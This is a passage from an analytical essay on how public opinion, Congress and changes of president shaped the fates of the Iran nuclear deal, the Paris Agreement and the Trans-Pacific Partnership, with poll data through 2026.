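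Very few Americans stood to lose money if the deal ended, because it mainly lifted the US sanctions that punished foreign companies for trading with Iran. A separate American embargo still barred US companies from most business there, with exceptions for civil aircraft, carpets and some foods. The French companies Total and Renault signed contracts in Iran while most of their American competitors stayed out. The big exception was Boeing, which agreed in December 2016 to sell Iran Air 80 airliners with a list price of $16.6 billion. It had delivered none by May 2018, when the US Treasury said it would revoke Boeing's licence for the sale. Boeing did not publicly fight the decision.

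The deal had sympathisers in the United States but, like SALT II, almost no domestic constituency. The companies with the most to lose were European, and their governments had no say over American sanctions.

### The withdrawal of May 2018

Trump had campaigned against the deal but kept it for more than a year. Under the review act, he was supposed to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying, and the sanctions waivers lapsed unless he renewed them, so he had to keep acting to preserve a deal he disliked. In October 2017 he refused to certify. This gave Congress 60 days to restore sanctions by a fast-track procedure, but the Republican majorities in both houses did not do so.

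On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the Iran nuclear deal and would reimpose sanctions. His officials argued that sanctions relief paid for Iran's "malign activities" in the Middle East and that the deal did not restrict Iran's ballistic missiles. The officials did not show that Iran had broken the deal. Kerr and Katzman report that officials in both the Obama and Trump administrations had certified Iran's compliance.

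The results of polls taken around the announcement varied as widely as those of 2015. The Pew figures below come from Pew Research Center's *Public Is Skeptical of the Iran Agreement* (2018), the Morning Consult figures from the Washington Examiner's *US support for Iran deal reaches highest level, new poll says*, and the Reuters figures from The Wire's *Less than one in three Americans supports US pullout*. The Jewish Virtual Library lists the CNN and CBS polls.

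| April–May 2018, per cent | For the deal or staying in | Against the deal or for leaving | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN: should the US withdraw? | 63 | 29 | 8 |
| Morning Consult/Politico: support the deal? | 56 | 26 | 18 |
| Reuters/Ipsos: stay or leave? | 42 | 29 | 28 |
| Pew: approve of the deal? | 32 | 40 | 28 |
| CBS: stay, leave, or don't know enough? | 21 | 21 | 58 |

In 2016, 2017 and 2018, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked Americans whether they supported taking part in an agreement that lifts some sanctions in exchange for strict limits on Iran's nuclear programme. *Americans Support Continued US Participation in Iran Deal* (Kafura and Dingwall, 2017) found 60 per cent in favour, the same as in 2016, and support rose to 66 per cent in 2018. In 2017, 73 per cent of Democrats, 58 per cent of independents and 48 per cent of Republicans were in favour.

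Republican voters were less opposed to the deal than the party's politicians made them appear. Arab American News reports that Republicans backed it by 46 per cent to 42 in the Morning Consult poll. In Pew's survey they disapproved of it by 53 per cent to 22, but 73 per cent had disapproved in September 2015. After Trump withdrew from the deal, respondents were much more evenly divided over his decision than over the deal itself. In Politico's polling that month, 54 per cent supported the deal and 28 per cent opposed it, while 42 per cent supported the withdrawal and 40 per cent opposed it.

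### The deal's content, the president and the public

A rival explanation is that public opinion played no part, and the deal fell because of its terms and because Donald Trump, who disliked it, became president.

The deal's flaws explain the opposition to it better than they explain when it ended. Important limits on enrichment were due to expire after ten to fifteen years, and the deal did not cover missiles. Four Senate Democrats voted against it, including Chuck Schumer, who would soon become the party's Senate leader. But the text had not changed since 2015, and the Republican Congress did not restore sanctions when it had the chance in late 2017.

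The change of president explains well why the United States withdrew in 2018. Hillary Clinton supported the deal, and it would very probably have outlasted that year if she had won the election, even with much the same public opinion. It is less clear that Trump was the only Republican who would have withdrawn. Weybrecht noted in 2015 that several Republican presidential candidates, including Marco Rubio, had promised to repudiate the deal. Republican voters gave them good reason to make that promise, and were also more likely than Democrats to have heard a lot about the deal.

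The polls fit poorly with the claim that agreements fall because the public doesn't support them. Approval on Pew's question was 21 per cent when the deal survived and had risen to 32 per cent when it fell. Public indifference probably mattered in a more limited way, by making it politically easy for Trump to leave.

A lack of support in Congress also shaped the deal. Weybrecht, following the law professor Jack Goldsmith, argues that Obama's lawyers designed it to get around a Congress that would never have made it binding on later presidents. A treaty might not have lasted either, since President George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on his own authority. However, a treaty with Iran would have needed votes from at least 21 Republican senators in 2015. A Republican president who wanted to leave would then have had to go against part of his own party, which might have protected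 the deal more than its legal status as a treaty.

### After the withdrawal

Iran kept to the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them in mid-2019. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. *Possible U.S. Return to Iran Nuclear Agreement* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) records that President Biden wanted to reverse Trump's decision. Talks on reviving the deal opened in Vienna in April 2021 and broke down in 2022. One obstacle was that Iran wanted Biden to guarantee that the next president would not leave the deal, which he had no power to do.

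Trump opened new talks in April 2025. *Six in 10 Americans Support US Participation in a Nuclear Agreement* (El Baz and Smeltz, 2025) reports that 61 per cent of Americans then favoured trading sanctions relief for nuclear limits, but that Republican support had dropped to 40 per cent. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. Iran then shut inspectors out of the bombed sites. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions in August, and the sanctions returned in late September.

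A larger war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Tehran and other cities. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reports a ceasefire on 8 April and a memorandum on 18 June that set a 60-day deadline for a final agreement on Iran's nuclear programme and sanctions. The deadline passed on 17 August without an agreement.

On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that the IAEA was still asking for access to the tunnels at Isfahan where it believes Iran keeps uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Iran refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. In early December Iran's foreign minister said talks were still possible if Washington was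 serious, while an Iranian naval commander said the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil exports, was still closed.

The war raised living costs in the United States, and after Republican losses in the midterm elections of November 2026, Vice President JD Vance wrote that "the reason we lost is the war". It is hard to establish whether leaving the deal led to the war. Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent only after the United States had left, but Netanyahu had opposed the deal from the beginning and might have attacked anyway.

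## The Paris Agreement and the two American withdrawals

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country sets its own target for greenhouse gas emissions and reports on its progress. President Obama joined it without asking the Senate. Negotiators from other countries had helped draft the agreement so that he could, having seen the Senate's opposition keep the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol.

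### Kyoto and the Senate's conditions

In July 1997, five months before governments met in Kyoto to agree on emission limits, the US Senate passed *S. Res. 98* (1997) by 95 votes to 0. Its main sponsors were Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, and Robert Byrd, the West Virginia Democrat who had led the Senate during the SALT II debate. The resolution opposed signing any agreement that set new limits for industrialised countries unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries over the same period. It also opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

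In Putnam's two-level game, a win-set is the set of agreements that would win ratification at home, and the Senate had published its own before the negotiators met. President Clinton's negotiators still accepted a protocol that failed the Senate's first condition. His administration signed it in 1998, but Clinton said he would not send it to the Senate until developing countries participated meaningfully, which they never did. Clinton's team knew how the Senate would vote and seems to have hoped to change the terms later.

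President George W. Bush ended that hope. In a letter dated 13 March 2001, he objected that the protocol exempted "80 percent of the world" and cited the 95 votes as proof of "a clear consensus" against it (White House, *Text of a Letter from the President*, 2001). *Why President Bush Is Right to Abandon the Kyoto Protocol* (Coon, 2001) dates Bush's announcement that the United States would not implement the protocol to 28 March. Byrd disagreed with the decision and told the Senate that he had urged the administration to keep negotiating (*U.S. Participation in Global Climate Change Response*, 2001). At least some of the 95 senators had been setting conditions for a climate treaty, not opposing one.

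### A treaty that needed no vote

The 1997 resolution applied to Kyoto and to any later climate agreement. By 2015 Republicans held 54 of the Senate's 100 seats, and a new climate treaty had no realistic chance of getting the 67 votes it needed. The Obama administration therefore needed an agreement that the president could join without the Senate's approval.

Werksman (2020), in *Remarks on the International Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, describes how this worked from the other side of the table, as a lead negotiator for the European Union. The negotiators came to understand that the agreement had to pass three tests:

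- It had to fall within the president's general powers over foreign policy.
- It could not create international obligations beyond those needed to carry out the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had already approved.
- The president had to be able to implement it under laws that Congress had already passed.

Nobody was sure exactly where these boundaries lay, so the administration wanted to stay well within them. A binding emissions target was the main risk, because Obama could not be certain of meeting one without new legislation.

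The Paris Agreement requires each country to submit an emissions target, update it every five years and report regularly on its emissions, but countries have no legal duty to meet their targets. At a 2013 conference in Warsaw, governments had already agreed to call the targets "contributions" instead of "commitments". Werksman says they chose "contributions" because it was "devoid of meaning". They also avoided calling the agreement a protocol, although in international law it is as much a treaty as the Kyoto Protocol.

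In *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, Milkoreit applies Putnam's model to the talks and finds that American domestic politics did much to produce this design. It also suited India and other developing countries, which did not want binding targets either. Governments had rejected a similar system of voluntary pledges in Copenhagen in 2009, and the Bush administration had wanted something like it before that, according to Columbia Law School.

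The design nearly failed on the last afternoon. Friedman (2015), in *How the world solved the ‘shall’ crisis*, reports that the American delegation found that "should" in earlier drafts had become "shall" in the final text. The sentence now required developed countries to adopt emissions targets covering the whole economy, but only encouraged developing countries to do more. Balkinization (2015), a law blog, explains that "should" made the sentence a goal to which the president could commit the country alone. John Kerry, the secretary of state, told the French hosts that the United States could not support the agreement unless they changed the word back. The French called it a clerical error, and an official read out the correction in a list of typographical fixes shortly before the conference adopted the text. A Malaysian negotiator, Gurdial Singh Nijar, complained that "the U.S. gets what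 it wants" and that his group had regarded "shall" as essential.

Some Republicans thought the administration had evaded the Constitution. Senator Mike Lee was among those who argued that the agreement had to go to the Senate, the American Institute of Physics reported in 2016. A witness from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had warned before the conference that other governments should not count on the United States to honour a promise made on the president's authority alone.

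### Two entries and two exits

The table shows how long each move took. The dates come mainly from Werksman, Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American withdrawals, and the United Nations' official notice of the second withdrawal, *United States of America* (2025).

| | President's decision | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| Obama joins | 3 September 2016 | 4 November 2016 |
| Trump leaves | 1 June 2017 | 4 November 2020 |
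| Biden rejoins | 20 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 |
| Trump leaves again | 20 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |

The first exit took more than three years because the agreement lets a country give notice only after three years of membership, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. Trump's first withdrawal took effect the day after he lost the 2020 election, and the United States was out for only 107 days. By 2025 the three years had passed again, so he had to wait only one year.

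### Leaving the 1992 convention

Trump kept the United States in the 1992 climate convention throughout his first term, but on 7 January 2026 he ordered the country out of it. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) prints his memorandum, which lists 66 bodies, 31 of them in the UN system. The memorandum followed a review of every international organisation and treaty to which the country belonged. Because the review was systematic, the list includes many obscure bodies, such as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and the International Cotton Advisory Committee, about which hardly any voters can have had an opinion.

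For UN bodies, the memorandum defined withdrawal as "ceasing participation in or funding to those entities", and for some weeks it was unclear whether the United States would formally leave the convention. It gave notice on 27 February 2026, and the exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the official record, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). In early December 2026 the United States was outside the Paris Agreement but still legally a party to the convention.

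The exit will probably go ahead. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, was considering a legal challenge (Ahmed, 2026, *Trump withdraws US from key climate treaty, deepening global pullback*), but US courts have refused to decide such cases before. Congress could forbid the withdrawal by statute, as it did for NATO. Sue Biniaz, for decades the State Department's main climate lawyer, told Carbon Brief in January that this was politically unlikely. The Democrats' gains in the November elections make it a little more likely, but Trump could veto the bill.

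Supporters of a binding agreement had argued during the Paris negotiations that treaties survive changes of government better when more than one branch of government ratifies them. The convention, which the Senate approved unanimously, is a test of this argument. Trump left the Paris Agreement in his first term but kept the convention, so its legal status may have helped for a while. That status was the same in 2026, however, and did not stop him once he wanted to leave.

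The Senate's approval could even make it harder to return. Michael Gerrard of Columbia University told E&E News, in *Trump erased the Senate’s 1992 vote on a climate treaty*, that no court has decided whether leaving a treaty cancels the Senate's original consent. If it does, a future president would need 67 votes again. Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, thinks it does and sees "no way back now" for the United States. Most of the lawyers Carbon Brief interviewed were more optimistic. Oona Hathaway of Yale pointed out that presidents had withdrawn the country from the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, and later rejoined both without another vote. These precedents are imperfect because the United States first joined both organizations under ordinary acts of Congress.

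### What voters wanted and how much they cared

Most Americans wanted to stay in the Paris Agreement. In November 2016, researchers at Yale and George Mason universities found that 69 per cent of registered voters thought the United States should participate, and 13 per cent thought it should not. A bare majority of Republicans, 51 per cent, also favoured participation. The interviewers described the agreement as one to limit the pollution that causes global warming. This description probably raised support, as descriptions of the Iran deal did.

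The Chicago Council on Global Affairs also found majority support for taking part in the agreement, with 71 per cent in favour in 2016, 62 per cent in 2017 and 68 per cent in 2018. The drop in 2017 followed Trump's announcement that the United States would leave, and it was much larger among Republicans, whose support fell from 57 to 37 per cent. They may have been following the president, and researchers tested this possibility in an experiment around the 2025 withdrawal.

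More Americans opposed each withdrawal than supported it. In a Washington Post/ABC News poll in June 2017, 59 per cent opposed Trump's decision and 28 per cent supported it, although 67 per cent of Republicans were in favour. In a January 2025 AP-NORC poll that included a neutral option, about half of Americans opposed leaving again and about two in ten supported it. Slightly less than half of Republicans were in favour.

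These majorities put little pressure on anyone. In 2016, Pew asked voters which issues were very important to their choice of president, and the environment came twelfth out of fourteen. In September 2024, climate change tied for last among ten issues. It was very important to 62 per cent of Kamala Harris's supporters and 11 per cent of Trump's, so the people most likely to object to a withdrawal were already voting against him.

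An agreement can lack public support because most people favour it without caring much about it, and the Paris Agreement is the clearest case of this. Both American withdrawals followed a change of president, and public opinion had not turned against the agreement before either one. It is harder to show that voters would have forgiven Trump if the issue had mattered more to them, since his loss in 2020 and his win in 2024 had little to do with the agreement.

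### Oil companies for staying, senators for leaving

Large companies mostly wanted the United States to stay in the agreement. ExxonMobil wrote to the White House in March 2017 to say so, and Shell, BP and ConocoPhillips took the same position. Even Cloud Peak Energy, a coal producer, asked Trump not to leave. Apple, Google, Microsoft and other companies bought newspaper advertisements urging him to stay. The secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, who had run ExxonMobil, also argued for staying.

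Scott Pruitt, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, and Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist, favored withdrawal. Twenty-two Republican senators, including the majority leader, Mitch McConnell, signed a letter urging it. The coal owner Robert Murray lobbied for it, as did free-market think tanks that had opposed climate treaties for two decades. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Global Warming Resolution Marks 10th Anniversary*, the institute's energy director, Myron Ebell, praised the Senate of 1997 for its "foresight and prudence". Ebell later ran Trump's transition team for the Environmental Protection Agency.

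The companies had far more money than the think tanks but lost because membership was worth little to them. An oil company that operates around the world has to follow the climate laws of the countries where it works, whether or not the United States is in the agreement. ExxonMobil wrote a letter because it wanted a predictable system and an American voice in it, but it had little reason to fight a president who was also cutting its taxes and loosening its regulations. In November 2024, its chief executive, Darren Woods, publicly advised Trump against leaving again, also without success. The agreement had prominent corporate supporters, but very few of them would lose money if the country left, so they were a weak domestic constituency.

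### What the withdrawals changed

The withdrawals coincided with large changes in American climate policy, but most of those changes did not require leaving the agreement. President Biden had promised to cut emissions to 50–52 per cent below 2005 levels by 2030. Trump could have replaced that with a weaker target and remained a member, because the agreement encourages countries to strengthen their targets but does not legally forbid weakening them (C2ES, 2017). Under domestic law, his administration repealed the official finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the basis for federal limits on them, and Congress cut back clean energy subsidies.

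The loss of funding is easier to connect with the withdrawals, although much of it also came before the formal exits. Carbon Brief reports that the Trump administration cancelled $4 billion of pledges to the Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries. The United States had also normally provided about 22 per cent of the convention secretariat's core budget, a share that Michael Bloomberg and other philanthropists have promised to cover.

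ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)* notes that the United States is still the only country to have left the agreement. Nicaragua and Syria joined after Trump announced the first American withdrawal, and UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026) records that 194 countries reaffirmed the agreement at the end of 2025. Membership overstates the agreement's success, however, because members choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them.

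It is also unclear how much the American absence has affected negotiations. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the annual climate talks in Antalya, Turkey, ended in November without agreement on a proposed "pact". Governments had also argued over fossil fuels at many earlier conferences that the United States attended. Biniaz thinks the remaining countries will miss the United States as a broker. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, expects better results without Trump's officials in the room. The administration has continued to exert influence despite leaving. In 2025 it threatened countries with tariffs if they backed a plan to cut shipping emissions, and governments postponed the plan.

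Many states and cities continued their own climate policies. The governors of California, New York and Washington founded the US Climate Alliance on the day of Trump's 2017 announcement, and about half the states eventually joined. At COP31 in Antalya, governors and members of Congress promised that the United States would return "with humility" (Volcovici, 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*). States control much of energy policy, but they can't join the agreement or restore the federal government's payments.

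### Why it is easy to leave and easy to rejoin

Obama could join the agreement alone because it needed no new law. When Trump withdrew, he therefore had no law to repeal, and no senators had to explain why they had turned against an agreement they had voted for. Slaughter (2015) saw some protection in the fact that a later president would have to repudiate the agreement explicitly, but Trump had campaigned on doing so.

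SALT II lasted in practice partly because it required so little. The Paris Agreement required even less, yet the United States left it. The difference is probably in how each government expected the others to respond. If the United States had openly broken the SALT II limits, the Soviet Union could have built more missiles. When the United States left the Paris Agreement, other countries had no good reason to raise their own emissions, and they imposed no penalty.

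The same design made it simple to return. Biden only had to sign a document and wait 30 days to rejoin the Paris Agreement, whereas he needed Iran's consent to revive the Iran deal. Nevitt and Patel argue, surely correctly, that such reversals make American promises less credible to everyone.

A more demanding agreement might not have done better, though. Kyoto had binding targets and penalties, and the United States never joined. *The Paris Agreement's weakness is also its strength* (Browne, 2025) attributes Kyoto's failure largely to those features. The United States has belonged to the Paris Agreement for nearly nine of the ten years since it came into force, although its government intended to stay for only about four and a half of those years.

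The waiting periods may now protect American membership more than a Senate vote would. If a president who takes office in January 2029 can rely on the 1992 vote, the United States could be back in both the convention and the Paris Agreement by late May. The three-year rule would then start again. A successor elected in 2032 could not take the country out of the Paris Agreement again before 2034, unless the outgoing president had already given notice.

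## The Trans-Pacific Partnership after the 2016 election

President Obama could join the Paris Agreement on his own, but he needed a vote in Congress to join the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement among twelve Pacific countries. He never got one. President Trump withdrew the United States on 23 January 2017, three days after taking office, and the other eleven countries put most of the agreement into force without the United States.

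### What the agreement contained

The twelve countries in the Trans-Pacific Partnership were the United States, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia, New Zealand, Chile, Peru, Singapore, Malaysia, Vietnam and Brunei, which together produced about 40 per cent of world output. They finished negotiating the agreement on 5 October 2015 and signed it in Auckland the following February.

Members promised to remove nearly all tariffs on each other's goods, some at once and some over as long as thirty years. Most of the agreement's thirty chapters covered subjects other than tariffs. They required governments to let workers form unions, limited favours to state-owned companies, lengthened copyright, and gave makers of biologic drugs (medicines produced from living cells) at least five years' protection from cheaper copies. One chapter let foreign companies sue governments before international panels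 instead of national courts, a system called investor–state dispute settlement.

Governments kept the drafts secret until November 2015. Under US trade law, negotiators consult outside advisers, who may read American proposals but not discuss them publicly. The Washington Post counted 566 of these advisers in 2014 and found that 85 per cent came from companies and trade associations. Unions had their own committee, but in December 2015 it came out against the agreement. Members of Congress could read drafts in a secure room but could not remove copies. WikiLeaks published several chapters from 2013 onwards, so much of the early public debate was about these leaks.

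### The votes of 2015

The TPP was to be an executive agreement requiring approval by a simple majority in both houses of Congress. Obama first needed trade promotion authority, a law in which Congress agrees to vote on finished trade agreements without amending them. Other governments were reluctant to make their final offers until he had it.

| Votes on trade promotion authority, 2015 | For | Against |
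|---|---|---|
| Senate, 22 May | 62 | 37 |
| House, 12 June | 219 | 211 |
| House, 18 June | 218 | 208 |
| Senate, 23 June, to end debate | 60 | 37 |
| Senate, 24 June | 60 | 38 |

The House had to vote twice because Democrats defeated a linked measure to help workers who lose their jobs to imports. They normally support such aid, but defeating it blocked the whole package. Republican leaders then brought back the negotiating authority alone. It passed with the votes of only 28 House Democrats and would have failed if five supporters had switched sides. In the Senate, it got exactly the 60 votes needed to end debate.

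The TPP itself probably had less support in Congress than trade promotion authority, since members who voted for the authority could still reject the agreement. Senator Orrin Hatch, the Republican who had led the authority's passage through the Senate, wanted twelve years' protection for biologic drugs. Australia and others had refused to accept that, so meeting his demand would have required reopening the talks. Senators from tobacco states objected to a clause that let governments bar tobacco companies from suing them. Mitch McConnell, the majority leader, said in December 2015 that Congress should not vote before the election. Obama never formally submitted the agreement, and his administration gave up on passing it a few days after Trump won.

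### Unions, environmental groups and two candidates

Unions, which mattered a great deal to Democrats in Congress, had fought trade agreements since NAFTA in the early 1990s. In March 2015 the AFL-CIO, the largest union federation, froze its campaign donations while it fought the bill on negotiating authority. The Teamsters, who represent lorry drivers and other workers, called the TPP "more than 5,000 pages of blather" in *Poll Shows Public Doubt of Trade Deals* (2016). Environmental groups such as the Sierra Club mainly feared lawsuits by investors. In January 2016, for example, a Canadian pipeline company used NAFTA to demand $15 billion from the United States for rejecting the Keystone XL oil pipeline.

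Hillary Clinton had promoted the TPP as Obama's secretary of state and called it the "gold standard" of trade agreements. She came out against it on 7 October 2015, two days after the talks ended and before the final text was public. Gallup's *Americans and the Economic Impact of the Trans-Pacific Partnership* notes that she was due to debate Bernie Sanders, a strong opponent of the TPP, the following Tuesday, and suggests that the debate was probably on her mind. In August 2016 she promised to oppose the agreement as president too. Trump called the TPP a "death blow for American manufacturing".

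Unlike the Iran deal, the TPP would probably have failed even if Clinton had won, at least in the form that governments had signed. Some of Clinton's allies expected her to accept a revised version, but she would still have needed votes in Congress that Obama could not get.

### What people thought of an agreement they had not heard of

In a New York Times/CBS News poll from around the time of the 2015 votes, nearly eight in ten Americans had heard little or nothing about the TPP. More than a year later, after both nominees had attacked the agreement, *Politico-Harvard poll* (Palmer, 2016) reported that 70 per cent had still heard or read nothing about it. Most of the 29 per cent who had heard of it opposed it.

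Polls that asked everyone for an opinion gave very different results. Business Insider's *POLL* (2016) reported a Chicago Council survey in which about six in ten Americans favoured the TPP. *Polling the TPP* (2016), a post on a trade law blog, prints the survey question, which described the TPP as a free trade agreement with Pacific nations, mentioned no costs, and offered four levels of support and opposition but no "don't know". The question also said that the United States was still negotiating the agreement, although the talks had ended months earlier. Rasmussen Reports' *GOPers, Unaffiliateds Down on TPP More Than Democrats Are* found that 27 per cent of likely voters viewed the TPP favourably in August 2016 and 48 per cent unfavourably.

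The Rasmussen poll also found that only 8 per cent had a very favourable opinion of the TPP, while 26 per cent had a very unfavourable one. According to the blog post, "No TPP" signs were everywhere, and nobody carried a "Yes TPP" sign. The TPP lacked public support because most people did not know it existed, and most of those who cared about it wanted to stop it.

Few voters seem to have chosen candidates for their positions on trade deals. Morning Consult (2016) found that renegotiating trade deals was a low priority even for Republican voters. *Trade Policy is Back in the News* (Guisinger 2020) used a large survey from the 2006 elections and found that only 31 per cent of respondents could say how their senators had voted on a trade agreement with Central America, compared with 58 per cent for a vote on Iraq. Agreeing with an incumbent about the Iraq vote raised the chance of voting for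 them by 30 percentage points, compared with only 5 for the trade vote. A member of Congress who opposed the TPP had more reason to worry about unions and business donors than about ordinary voters.

### Whether the voters or the candidates moved first

Republican voters turned against trade agreements after Trump entered the race. Guisinger shows that as late as 2012 almost identical shares of Republicans and Democrats wanted new limits on imports. In May 2015 about half of Republicans told Pew that free trade agreements were good for the country, and about four in ten called them bad. Trump announced his candidacy the next month. Only he and one other Republican candidate argued for protection in their announcements, and only he discussed tariffs on China. By August 2016 about six in ten Republicans called trade agreements bad.

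Democrats did not follow their candidates in the same way. Pew Research Center found in 2016 that most Clinton supporters had a positive impression of the TPP, even though she and Sanders both opposed it. Perhaps they were following Obama, who was still campaigning for it.

The timing suggests that Trump led Republican opinion, but complaints about trade predated his campaign. In surveys that Guisinger ran in 2006 and 2010, more than 60 per cent of people thought trade hurt American employment, although over 70 per cent thought it made no difference to their own job or didn't know. Some Republicans in Congress had also attacked Obama's trade plans before Trump ran. The polls questioned different people each time, so part of the change in Republican opinion may have come from opponents of trade joining the party and supporters of trade leaving it. Public opinion can hardly have led the candidates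 on the TPP, because most people had no opinion about it.

Even so, Trump's influence on Republican voters can't be the whole explanation. The June 2015 votes were already close, and he had been a candidate for only two days when the House voted for the second time.

### Why business support was not enough

The US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers, the Business Roundtable and the main farm lobby all endorsed the TPP. It had a much stronger domestic constituency than SALT II or the Iran deal, and its supporters had more money than its opponents.

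One weakness of the TPP was that its gains were small and lay in the future. The United States already had trade agreements with six of the other eleven countries. In May 2016 the US International Trade Commission estimated that the TPP would make the US economy 0.15 per cent larger by 2032 than it would otherwise be. Companies had not yet built factories or supply chains that depended on the TPP, as many had with NAFTA, which President Trump replaced with a similar agreement instead of abandoning.

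Business was also less united than the endorsements suggest. Ford opposed the TPP because it had no enforceable rules against countries that hold down their currencies to help their exporters. Drug and tobacco companies usually lobby for trade agreements, but they had reasons to hold out for changes to this one. Drug companies wanted longer protection, and tobacco companies wanted back their right to sue. Supporters needed majorities in both houses, so opponents could block the agreement just by making party leaders doubt that the votes were there. After the election, companies had little reason to fight Trump over an agreement that Congress had already set aside.

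### A model of candidates who promise to leave

*Why Exit from International Agreements?* (Melnick 2023) uses the TPP to introduce a formal model of why a candidate might promise to leave an agreement that makes the country richer. In the model, the agreement raises national income but shifts a larger share of it to one group, the winners. Two candidates each promise to stay or leave, and to move some income from the winners to the losers. Moving income is hard for both, but harder for the "incompetent" candidate, a political outsider who struggles to change policy. Leaving shrinks national income from 1 to a fraction γ but gives the losers a larger share of what remains.

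Suppose national income is 100 inside the agreement, with 70 going to winners and 30 to losers. Outside it, income is 95 (so γ is 0.95), with 57 going to winners and 38 to losers. The insider promises to stay and transfer 5 to the losers, which gives them 35. The outsider cannot transfer income, so he can offer the losers 30 inside the agreement or 38 outside it. He promises to leave, and the losers prefer him. If the insider transferred 9, both groups would be better off than after an exit, with 61 for winners and 39 for losers. She stops at 5 because a larger transfer would take more effort and lose her more of the winners' votes.

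Each candidate promises to leave the agreement if γ, which is higher when leaving does less damage, reaches a certain threshold. The outsider's threshold is lower, so under some conditions only he promises to leave. Both thresholds fall as the number of losers rises, because compensating more people costs more. Melnick argues that the outsider's weakness makes his promise credible, since he has no better way to help the losers. But the model doesn't test whether voters believe him, because it assumes that candidates keep their promises.

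The model also fits the TPP only loosely. The United States had not joined, so the agreement had not yet created any winners or losers. Melnick suggests, plausibly, that electoral pressure forced Clinton to drop her support, but Clinton did so eight months before the Trump speech that the paper quotes, when her immediate rival was Sanders. The model predicts that once both candidates promise to leave an agreement, the losers will return to the more competent candidate. Both candidates opposed the TPP in 2016, yet many manufacturing areas moved towards Trump, perhaps because voters there doubted that Clinton's opposition was sincere. The model also assumes that people vote on how trade affects their own income, but most of Guisinger's respondents saw no such effect. Trump drew on a long resentment of agreements already in force, such as NAFTA, and the model may explain that resentment better.

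### The American exit and the eleven who went ahead

In a memorandum of 23 January 2017, Trump directed the US trade representative to withdraw the country's signature from the Trans-Pacific Partnership. Congress had no part in the decision, which Sanders and several union leaders welcomed. President Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement on his first day in office but never tried to rejoin the trade agreement.

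The US withdrawal prevented the original agreement from taking effect. The TPP could take effect without all twelve signatories only if those that ratified it produced at least 85 per cent of the group's combined output, and the United States alone produced about 60 per cent. The other eleven, led by Japan, wrote a new treaty, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), that needed only six ratifications. They signed it in March 2018, and it entered into force on 30 December that year.

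Global Affairs Canada's *Official agreement and side instruments* confirms that the new treaty incorporates every chapter of the old one. The eleven remaining countries suspended 22 provisions, half of them on intellectual property. The United States had demanded most of these, including the longer copyright term and the protection for biologic drugs. The countries also narrowed the range of disputes that investors could take to international panels. They suspended the provisions instead of deleting them, so they could restore them if the United States came back.

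Trade agreements can survive the loss of a member more easily than a two-country arms treaty. Australian farmers still wanted lower tariffs in Japan, and the American exit made those lower tariffs more valuable. In 2019 Japan charged about 27 per cent on Australian beef and 38.5 per cent on American beef. A limited deal with Japan gave American farmers similar cuts from January 2020, which removed one of their best reasons to press for the United States to rejoin.

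The new agreement also survived changes of government. New Zealand's Labour Party opposed the TPP before taking office, then signed its successor. Gabriel Boric voted against the successor agreement as a member of Chile's Congress, but his government completed ratification in 2022. Britain became the twelfth member on 15 December 2024, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *CPTPP Accession*. The agreement is still much smaller than the one Obama signed. The Australian trade minister's *Australia welcomes substantial conclusion of Costa Rica’s CPTPP accession* puts the twelve members at nearly 15 per cent of world output.

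Costa Rica was expected to be the thirteenth member. It applied in 2022 and largely finished negotiating in May 2026 (León, 2026, *De impulsar Transpacífico a ordenar su archivo*). President Laura Fernández had supported membership during her campaign. In September, dairy and cattle farmers learned that the government planned to sign in November without consulting them, and they protested. On 28 October, Fernández rejected the agreement and dismissed her trade minister, whom she blamed for secrecy (Villalobos, 2026, *Laura Fernández rechaza Acuerdo Transpacífico y despide a ministra de Comercio Exterior*). Four anonymous sources told La Nación, a Costa Rican newspaper, that the real reason was the 2028 municipal elections. On either account, organised farmers reversed the government's policy within two months, while the same president remained in office.

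Other governments still want to join. CPTPP members agreed in late November 2026 to open talks with Indonesia, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates, according to Tuoi Tre News' *CPTPP opens accession talks with UAE, Indonesia and Philippines* (2026). Uruguay is further along, but MercoPress' *Uruguay will not announce its CPTPP accession this year* (2026) reports that the country's foreign minister has promised to consult businesses and trade unions before going ahead.

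## Agreements made against public opinion in Panama, Greece and South Korea

Polls found more people against than for the Panama Canal treaties of 1977, the Prespa Agreement of 2018 and the 2015 agreement between South Korea and Japan on wartime "comfort women". All three were much better known than the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which few Americans had heard of. These cases suggest that public hostility is not enough to bring an agreement down. Critics of all three won office: Ronald Reagan in the United States, Kyriakos Mitsotakis in Greece, Hristijan Mickoski in North Macedonia and Moon Jae-in in South Korea. Only Moon dismantled the agreement he had criticised, and he did so without cancelling it.

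### The Panama Canal treaties

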